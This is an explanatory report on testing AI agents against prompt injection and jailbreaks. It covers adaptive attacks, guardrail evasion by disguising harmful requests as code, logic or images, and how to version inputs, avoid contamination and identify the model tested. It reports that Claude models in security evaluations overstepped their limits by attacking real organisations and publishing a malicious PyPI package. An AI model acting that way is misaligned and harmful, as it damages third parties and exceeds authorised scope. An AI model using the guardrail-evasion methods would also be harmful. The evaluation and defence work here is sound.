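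Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. The researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every scenario in a selected set. An automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

### Later tests and the defences that held up

Ma and colleagues object that people often helped to create the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which makes them hard to reproduce or to run on many systems. In their own automated benchmark, a language model writes an injection and revises it for six rounds per target, given only its success rate. They tested ten defences and five models this way. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% under the standard attack to 28.0% under the adaptive one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports a higher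 success rate for adaptive attacks, averaged across defences. For agents built on the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

Some defences did much better, particularly those that restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about what the user's task permits. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on Progent and on a similar defence called ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in any category of user request, and neither defence reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by more than 7 percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective overall but reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models. Several of these researchers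 also developed ROPE, so independent researchers need to check its result.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent against an adaptive attack in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The original attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the known attack, so a rate below 4.2% suggests that the adapted attack was weak. The researchers suspect that the wording they chose to fool Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they work for a company that builds security tools on this type of defence.

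*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that depended on the model's own judgement eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This supports using controls outside the model, although a leaked secret is easier to define in code than a refund that breaks store policy.

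The jailbreak defence with the strongest record is a set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers, and nobody found a method that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Participants had also failed to find such a method against an earlier version, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The claim that nobody found such a method should therefore include the 1,700 hours.

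The table shows fixed and adaptive results side by side. The rows come from different test set-ups, so only the two rates within a row are comparable.

| System | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Effort behind the adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NIST) | 11% | 81% | Team exercise, with attacks developed on separate tasks |
| MetaSecAlign (*The Attacker Moves Second*) | 2% | 96% | Automated search with a large computing budget |
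| PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini (Ma and colleagues) | 0.0% | 28.0% | Six automated rounds per target |
| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B (Narisetty and colleagues) | 4.2% | 2.6% | One handwritten attack, three runs |

### Rewording, faults and repeated runs

A fixed test of ordinary tasks has a similar weakness, because it usually includes only one wording of each request, run once. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on the airline part of τ-bench. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, tested five rewordings of it, and separately injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

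Most models handled the faults and changes in data format well. Sensitivity to rewording varied considerably between models, and all of them were inconsistent across identical runs, even though testers used the least random setting wherever the developer allowed it. The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, averaged over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

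The average success rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose the retailer's agent completes 95% of ordinary requests. It might always fail on the same 5%, in which case staff can identify those requests and handle them by hand. Or every request might have a 5% chance of failure, in which case nobody can tell in advance which requests will fail. A customer who makes five requests would then have about a 23% chance of at least one failure. The consistency score would be 1 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

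The high scores for handling faults and format changes may partly reflect an easy test. The researchers say they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They also used one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

Ordinary variation in users' requests affects the results of attack tests too. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks achieved 17.3% of their goals when the user's request specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when the request left the action to a document, such as a to-do list. A retailer whose staff tell the agent to "deal with whatever the supplier's note asks for" would learn little from a test that contained only precise requests.

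### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 independent goals and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^100. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. Zero failures in 100 trials therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a vendor who claims a failure rate of at most 2% needs about 150 trials without a failure.

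A few successful attacks quickly raise the upper limit on the success rate. If an attacker achieves 9 of 500 goals, the measured rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.1%. The limit falls below 2% only if the attacker achieves four or fewer of the 500 goals.

The calculation requires independent trials. If the 100 trials consist of ten goals with ten runs each, and every goal either always succeeds or never does, the evaluator effectively has ten trials, and zero failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. For the 15,000 attacks without a leak, the rule would give a limit of 0.02%, but these came from one automated attacker that produced long series of related attempts, and another attacker might have tried different attacks.

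Small counts also make comparisons uncertain. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, GPT-5.4 had a 7% attack success rate on one scenario (95% interval 1% to 30%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had 60% (36% to 80%). These intervals are wide, but the difference is clear because they don't overlap. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to an older system and 2 in 226,000 to a newer one, less than half the rate per query. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries independent, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newer system about a quarter of the time.

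### Listed questions and similar questions

Whether 9 successes in 500 support the vendor's claim depends on which goals the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) proposes a statistical model that makes such choices explicit. It separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The vendor can say that the attacker achieved fewer than 2% of these 500 goals in this run, but not yet, at 95% confidence, that the rate for similar goals is below 2%.

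The two quantities have different margins of error. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of runs of each. Let σ²(between) be the variance in the true success rate from one question to another, and σ²(within) the average variance between runs of the same question. The variance of the measured average is then

- σ²(within) / (n × k) for the listed questions
- σ²(between) / n + σ²(within) / (n × k) for similar questions.

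Running each question more times shrinks only the second term. For example, suppose 100 questions have an average success rate of 80%, with σ²(between) = 0.10 and σ²(within) = 0.06. With one run per question, the 95% margin is about ±4.8 percentage points for the success rate on those 100 questions and ±7.8 for the rate on similar questions. Ten runs per question reduce these margins to ±1.5 and ±6.4. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore spend most of the budget on new questions.

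According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, evaluators often fail to state whether they mean accuracy on the listed questions or on similar ones. In the analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly on the listed questions but not on similar ones. The analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but their results on the same question varied more from run to run in one set than in the other. A regression model can give narrower margins of error for similar questions than the simple formula does, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

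Neither margin covers an attacker who looks for the worst case. The statistics for similar questions assume that future inputs resemble a random draw from the population the test sampled. This may be reasonable for customers' everyday requests, but an attacker picks inputs unlike the ones the defence handles well. If the claim concerns adaptive attackers, a larger fixed test narrows the interval around the wrong quantity.

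### Reporting a fixed and an adaptive test together

Adaptive tests are expensive and hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate them, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. If every evaluator designs a different attack, a gap between two defences' scores may reflect the attackers' skill. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that researchers seldom publish adaptive attacks in a form others can run, which makes comparison with earlier work difficult. A buyer choosing between two agents might reasonably prefer an easy test that both have taken.

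Automation has weakened the objection since 2020. Ma and colleagues and Jain and colleagues each use the same procedure for every system, but the attacks it generates differ. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, with scenarios and scoring unchanged. Coding assistants can also do part of the specialist's work. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of three defences, worked out its assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. But a single automated attacker can miss attacks that others find. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks when they pooled three attacker models as with the best one alone. Developers can also tune their defences to a procedure once it becomes a standard.

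An evaluation report should include results from both a fixed test and an adaptive one. A common fixed test lets a buyer compare systems under the same conditions, provided the developers have not trained on it. An adaptive test provides the evidence needed to claim that a system resists determined attackers. Evaluators can also make the fixed test harder by including attacks that worked on robust models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true.

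The result of an adaptive attack is hard to interpret unless readers know how much effort went into it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% when the same attacker had the largest budget.

An adaptive attack that never succeeds needs an explanation as well. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence of the same name against a published adaptive attack program, but in most configurations the program never achieved a first success from which to improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to fixed attacks. It is useful to run the same attacker against the agent with its defence switched off. If the attacker fails there too, the test has not measured the defence.

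For the retailer's agent, the vendor might report a 0.4% attack success rate on a public set of 500 attacks, with one attempt each, and a 1.8% rate in an adaptive test of 500 goals, with ten attempts each. The vendor would also state who or what carried out the adaptive attacks, how many hours and queries the attackers used, and whether they could read the defence's code. These totals should include practice, because an attacker limited to ten attempts on the live store may first have made thousands on a copy of the agent. Leaving those out would understate the effort the attack took.

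## Fixing the test inputs and giving them versions

Suppose the vendor repeats its fixed test of 500 attacks six months later, and the attack success rate has risen from 0.4% to 1.2%. The new version of the agent may be less robust, but someone may also have added harder attacks, reworded the agent's instructions or raised a time limit that used to cut some attacks short. The vendor can rule out such changes to the test only if it knows exactly what went into both tests.

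### What counts as an input

Here, an input is anything a tester chooses, other than the model and its settings, that could change the result. Inputs include the attacks, the software around them, the limits on the run and the grader. Testers have three common ways to keep these inputs fixed.

A version number is a label a maintainer gives to one release of a test or program. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how the organisation uses version numbers for its own runs of a coding test. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled the scaffold, the software environment and the token limits (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Scores rose significantly, so it called the result version 2.0.0, reran key models and left older results out of its default chart. Later changes that it did not expect to affect scores became versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3.

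Version numbers only work if someone remembers to change them. A commit, which is a saved state of a set of files in version-control software such as Git, is more dependable because the software calculates its identifier from the contents. If anyone edits a prompt and commits the change, the new commit has a different identifier, so a report that cites a commit identifies the exact wording of each prompt.

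A container packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it runs much the same way on another computer. Testers can save a container as an image and reuse it years later. They should cite the image's unique identifier, because a name such as "latest" may later refer to a different image. Some conditions can still vary, such as outside services and the speed of the computer. An agent on a slow server completes fewer steps in ten minutes, so limits on steps or tokens are easier to reproduce than time limits.

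The entries in the last column are invented.

| Input | What to record | Example for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items and exclusions | Version of the set, every item left out, and why | Refund attacks 1.2, all 500 items |
| Prompts | Full text of the agent's instructions and of each task, by commit | Retailer's system prompt, commit 7c41e0a |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and permissions, as the model receives them | Order lookup, product search, refunds up to $500 |
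| Scaffold | Version of the control loop and of any filters | Agent 4.1 with its injection filter on |
| Harness | Version of the test software, and how it treats crashes and retries | Harness 2.3, one retry after a crash |
| Software environment | Container image and starting data | Image of 3 August 2026 with a copy of 2,000 orders |
| Network access | What the prompt says, what the configuration allows, and what a connection test finds | Prompt silent, access blocked, all outside connections failed |
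| Limits | Time, steps and tokens per attempt | 40 steps or 200,000 tokens |
| Grader | Version, instructions and threshold for success | Database check 1.4, any forbidden refund counts |

### One coding test on 477, 489 and 500 tasks

SWE-bench Verified measures coding skill rather than robustness, but developers have published enough about their runs to show how much evaluations with the same benchmark name can differ. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The harness then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the task counts as solved only if they all pass.

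Developers have not always used all 500 tasks, and their other inputs have differed too.

| Test run | Tasks | Some of the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by Anthropic | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, by Anthropic | 500 | Command line and file editor, no extended thinking |
| GPT-5 at launch, by OpenAI | 477 | High reasoning effort, with an extra prompt about checking solutions |
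| Several developers' models, by Epoch AI | 484 | Command line and two editing tools, no network access |

These choices often have sensible reasons. According to *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI left out 23 tasks because they did not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI listed all 23, so anyone with task-by-task results for another model can calculate that model's score on the same 477 tasks.

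Without task-by-task results, a reader can only calculate limits. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 382 of 477 tasks, or 80.1%. If the model would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 382/500, or 76.4%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 405/500, or 81.0%. In general, a model that solves s of the m tasks tested, from a full set of N, has a full score between

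s / N and (s + N − m) / N.

The gap between the limits is (N − m)/N, which is 4.6 percentage points for 477 of 500 tasks and 2.2 for 489. A model that solved 79% of all 500 could be ahead of the model that scored 80.1% or behind it.

Something close to this happened with GPT-5. At launch, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9%, or about 357 of 477 tasks. On the full set of 500, the score could have been anywhere from 71.4% to 76.0%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks GPT-5 solved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* had reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all 500, so GPT-5 appeared to lead by 2.2 points. A month after launch, OpenAI had fixed the problem and announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it now used all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score then as 72.8%, which reduces the lead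 to 0.1 points. If nothing else changed, GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 restored tasks. Chance variation or another change of set-up could also explain part of the drop.

Excluding tasks usually changes a score by much less than the maximum possible amount. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect was 3.2 percentage points, but Epoch AI expects a far smaller one because 11 of the 16 tasks had been solved in at least one run on an earlier leaderboard.

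Changes to the rest of the set-up can affect a score more than leaving out some tasks. Anthropic also published "high compute" results for Claude 4, for which it generated several solutions to each task, discarded those that broke existing tests the model could see, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Sonnet 4's score on the same 500 tasks rose from 72.7% to 80.2%, a larger gain than leaving out 23 tasks could produce.

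The number of trials also varies, with Anthropic averaging its result over 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. This is less of a problem, because averaging more trials makes a score steadier without systematically raising or lowering it. If the variance between runs of the same task were 0.05, the 95% margin of error for these 500 tasks would be about ±0.9 points with 5 trials and ±0.4 with 25.

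OpenAI gave GPT-5 an extra prompt that emphasised thorough checking, and noted that the same prompt had not helped its older model o3. Giving each model the prompt that suits it is a reasonable way to measure what each can do, but the gap between their scores then reflects the prompts as well as the models. The SWE-bench website deals with this by keeping a separate "Bash Only" comparison of language models alongside its full leaderboard of all kinds of coding systems.

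Graders change too. On MultiChallenge, which tests how well models follow instructions over a long conversation, OpenAI found that the default grader, GPT-4o, often scored responses wrongly, and replaced it with o3-mini. The new scores are probably more accurate, but readers can't compare them with scores from the old grader.

Exclusions are more dangerous in a robustness test, where the claimed failure rate is close to zero. Suppose 20 of the vendor's 500 goals crash the harness, and the attacker achieves 9 of the other 480. The measured rate is 1.9%, just inside the vendor's 2% limit. If the 20 had run, the rate across all 500 could have been anywhere from 1.8% to 5.8%. Recording the crashes as blocked attacks would be even worse, because the agent never faced those attacks. Testers should decide which items to exclude before they test the agent, for example by checking that each forbidden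 refund is possible in the copied store.

### One field in a guardrail test

A list of every prompt, tool and attack can still omit an input that determines the result. A guardrail is a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model and blocks those that look harmful. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when testers send disguised requests to a model behind a guardrail. One disguise hides the harmful request inside Python code for the model to complete, and another rewrites it in formal logic.

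Each test item then has two texts, the disguised prompt and the plain request behind it. In real use the guardrail receives only the disguised prompt, but a test harness can pass it either one. The researchers ran the guardrail WildGuard on each type of text in front of two open-weight models, with 100 requests per setting and the same models, attacks and grader throughout. The table gives the attack success rates.

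| Model and disguise | No guardrail | Guardrail reads the disguised prompt | Guardrail reads the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

When WildGuard received the disguised prompt, it lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points. When it received the plain request instead, it appeared to lower attack success by 38 to 59 points, roughly two and a half to six times as much. Someone who saw only the 1% figure would conclude that WildGuard is excellent at recognising disguised attacks, although it received none in those runs.

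A careful tester could make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference code they worked from uses a single prompt field for every stage of the defence, so it can't distinguish the text the attacker sent from the text stored in the benchmark. A widely used benchmark of attacks through images stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. The researchers also examined four other published harnesses and found similar risks, but no published score inflated by the problem. Their study shows that the error is easy to make and can be large, but not that it is common.

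The size of the error also depends on what a defence does with the text. ECSO describes an attached image in words and then has the model answer again from the description. It appeared to cut attack success against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points when given the plain request, but by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, when given the disguised prompt. The researchers had collected those two results on different days, so they reran four of the comparisons with both versions together, and gaps of 23 to 49 points remained. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the incoming prompt several times and picks an answer by majority vote, and the choice of text made no significant difference to its results. Most of these tests used two small models and two disguises, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

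A harness can prevent the error by storing the two texts in separate, clearly named fields and recording which one each component received. Zhang and colleagues also recommend counting the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Testers can do this easily by searching for the fixed message a guardrail returns when it blocks a request. When WildGuard checked the disguised prompts, it produced only 41–45% of the refusals, and the models produced the rest.

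The same count showed a gap in coverage. The researchers placed InternVL3-8B behind a guardrail that reads only text, then presented harmful requests as pictures of text. The model refused 91 of 100, and the guardrail blocked none because it never received the pictures. A retailer who relied on the combined figure and later switched to a more compliant model could lose nearly all of that protection.

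### Network access that nobody intended

A written record of the inputs can also be false. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a target computer on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to Anthropic's partner Irregular, had an open internet connection. Anthropic says neither company knew about the connection.

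In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In another exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company when it had trouble reaching the fictional target. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone noticed.

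An evaluator who copied the network setting from the prompt into a report would have wrongly written "no internet access". The report needs to record the network access described in the prompt, the access the testers meant to allow, and the access the machines actually had. To check actual access, the harness can try to connect to outside addresses from every machine in the test before the run starts, and log all connections during it. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

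The open connection also changed what the tests measured. A model with internet access can download tools, look up answers or attack computers the exercise's designers never considered. Coding tests have a similar weakness because the correct solution may be online. Epoch AI therefore blocks network access in its runs of SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human programmer's fix.

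Testers sometimes give a model live internet access deliberately. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute did this with Claude Mythos 5 in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Two reports that both list "internet access: yes" could therefore describe very different tests, one in which the testers planned for contact with real systems and one in which they thought it impossible.

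The prompts had left out another important input, the list of systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks stating the limits clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, but in September it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real. The misleading prompts are therefore only part of the explanation.

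### When a frozen test leaks

Keeping a test unchanged makes results from different years comparable, but the longer its items are public, the more likely they are to end up in training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being any better at the task, which researchers call contamination. This problem also affects robustness tests, because a defence trained on published attacks may block those but miss new ones, as PIGuard did when Liu tested it on unfamiliar material.

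OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly for this reason. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

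OpenAI's other reason was that many tasks were faulty. It examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
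- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for o3. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of all 500 tasks.

Faulty tasks lower the scores of models that write correct code, while contamination raises the scores of models that remember the answers. Together, the two problems can reward memory, because a model that has seen the original fix knows the unstated details that the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not require, and the model's written reasoning correctly placed that parameter in a particular release of the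 software.

Later scores fit this explanation. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with the original hidden tests, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. It may have remembered some answers. A very capable model might also guess what the tests check for from the style of the surrounding code, and the benchmark's developers have repaired some tasks over time. OpenAI's examples prove that models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score.

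A new test can have faults of its own. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but later audited it too. An automated review flagged 200 of its 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

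### Renewing a test without losing the comparison

Replacing test items limits the damage from leaked or faulty ones, but testers then can't directly compare this year's scores with last year's. They can reduce this problem in several ways.

The simplest way to version a test is to publish changes as numbered releases, each with a list of what changed, and to put the version number beside every score. For example, a footnote on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5 explains that some results on the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam differ slightly from those in an earlier post because the earlier runs used a previous version of the benchmark. Without the footnote, a reader might have attributed the difference to a change in the model.

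Readers can see from version numbers that two scores may not be comparable. To make a comparison possible, testers need to run some of the same systems on both versions. Suppose attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the retailer's old agent on version 1 of the test, and 3% of the time against its new agent on version 2. The new agent looks worse. But if the tester then runs the old agent on version 2 and attacks succeed 6% of the time, the new agent is the more robust of the two, and the new attacks are harder to resist.

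Version 2 will not necessarily triple every system's attack success rate. The rate would probably rise more for an agent whose developers had tuned it to the old attacks than for one whose developers had never seen them. Rerunning each system that matters is therefore safer than multiplying old scores by a single factor. Testers could instead keep some old items in the new version and compare systems on those alone, but those items are the most likely to have leaked.

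Held-out items, which the tester never publishes, offer some protection against leaks and a way to detect them. For example, a tester might write 600 new attacks, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally hard. If 3 of the 300 public attacks (1%) and 18 of the 300 private ones (6%) later succeed against an agent, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about ±3. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developers have probably trained or tuned the agent on the public half. The private half gives the better estimate of how the agent handles new attacks of the same kind.

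Keeping test items private makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and hidden tests were public. Private items can also leak, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the items there, and the developer could keep them. A tester can limit both problems by letting a few trusted reviewers inspect the private items and by publishing each batch once a new one has replaced it.

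For test items that become public, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and asking developers to filter their training data for canary strings. A canary string is a distinctive sequence of characters that the tester puts in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and remove those files before training. It works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the items elsewhere also copy the string. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately from scratch, although it acknowledges that these take far more resources than tasks collected from public projects.

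Testers should do the overlapping runs as soon as a new version is ready. They can store old attacks and containers indefinitely, but if the old agent depends on a model that its developer hosts, they can run it only until the developer changes or withdraws that model.

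## Identifying the model that was tested

The vendor's full claim identifies the model behind the retailer's agent as the snapshot of 3 August 2026. A report that gives only the name "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is much less specific. One product name can cover several sets of weights, which different companies may run with different instructions and filters. Any of these can affect a robustness score, and a provider can change most of them without telling anyone.

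### Weights, snapshots, endpoints and products

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If the developer publishes them, an evaluator can identify them exactly with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weight files and changes if they do. Otherwise, an outsider has to rely on the name the developer gives the model.

A model's name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or to whichever version the developer currently prefers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested models through their APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests. One name they used, `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, contains a date, which suggests a snapshot, while `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` seems to refer to whichever version is newest. An evaluator can't tell from the name which kind `claude-opus-4-6` is,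 and has to check the documentation.

An endpoint is the address that receives requests, together with the machines and software behind it. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, so *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a hosted model by its name, provider, limits and time of measurement. A product, such as the ChatGPT app or the retailer's agent, adds a system prompt, tools and filters, and sometimes a router that picks a model for each request.

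| What the name may mean | Identifier an evaluator can obtain | What can change without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the files, if they are public | Nothing in a saved copy, but the download page may later offer different files |
| Snapshot | Dated model name | The hardware, software and numerical precision used to run it |
| Endpoint | Provider, endpoint name, time of each request, any version code in the response | All of the above, and sometimes the weights |
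| Product | Product and plan, date, visible settings | All of the above, plus the system prompt, tools and filters |

Some providers return a version code. OpenAI, for example, has a `system_fingerprint` field that helps users notice changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

Evaluators who test a model before its release should also record whether the version they tested is the one the developer released. The two versions differed for Llama 4 Maverick, and a developer may continue training a model after outside testers have finished. If the developer won't confirm that the versions match, evaluators should describe the one they tested as a pre-release version and make no claims about the released one.

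### The same weights on different servers

The same weights can score differently depending on the software that runs them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on a reference program and on five popular inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and output settings the same. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the engine Ollama.

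Much of that gap came from Ollama's hidden defaults. Ollama penalises words the model has already used, which interferes with step-by-step reasoning. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra start-of-text marker, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Smaller differences between engines remained after such corrections because the engines do arithmetic differently.

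The choice of engine affected safety too. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to attack varied by 8.9 points between engines. All five models are small. The engines changed their scores more than their rankings, which matched those on the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. But a claim with a 2% limit depends on the score, and a difference of 8.9 points would easily invalidate it.

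A retailer that runs its own model can fix the engine and its settings. One that buys access from a hosting company usually can't see them, but it can test whether the host's responses match those of the published weights. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester collects about ten responses to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the host, and the same number from a reference copy of the model. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The tester then calculates

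distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host),

where S is the average similarity between responses to the same prompt. If both run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be equal apart from chance, and the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester repeats the calculation with two sets of responses that both come from the reference copy.

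In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models failed this test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that an endpoint's responses differ from those of the published weights, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. One possible reason is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. A pass does not prove that the endpoint uses the published weights. In simulations, the test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77% of the time, and it was less sensitive in the form that Gao and colleagues used on commercial hosts. A host could also recognise the test prompts and use the right model only for those. Ruling this out would require proof from the hardware. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.

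A year later, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam 32 times on each host and still found surprising differences between hosts (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

### Chat products and their APIs

Evaluators usually test through an API because it is easier to automate, but most people use the chat product. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API.

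Some gaps were much larger. One benchmark measures flattery with two versions of each dispute that reverse who is in the right. The rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the user in both versions was 28 points higher in the chat product than through the API. Some rankings also reversed between the API and the chat product. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in ChatGPT.

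Wang and colleagues tried to imitate each product by adding a publicly circulating copy of its system prompt to the API requests, but the average size of the gap between product and API fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been out of date, and the product and the API may even have used different weights, which outsiders cannot check. Evaluators therefore have to test the product itself to make claims about it. None of the nine benchmarks involved attacks, so the gap in robustness could be larger or smaller, and a product with extra filters may well be more robust than its API.

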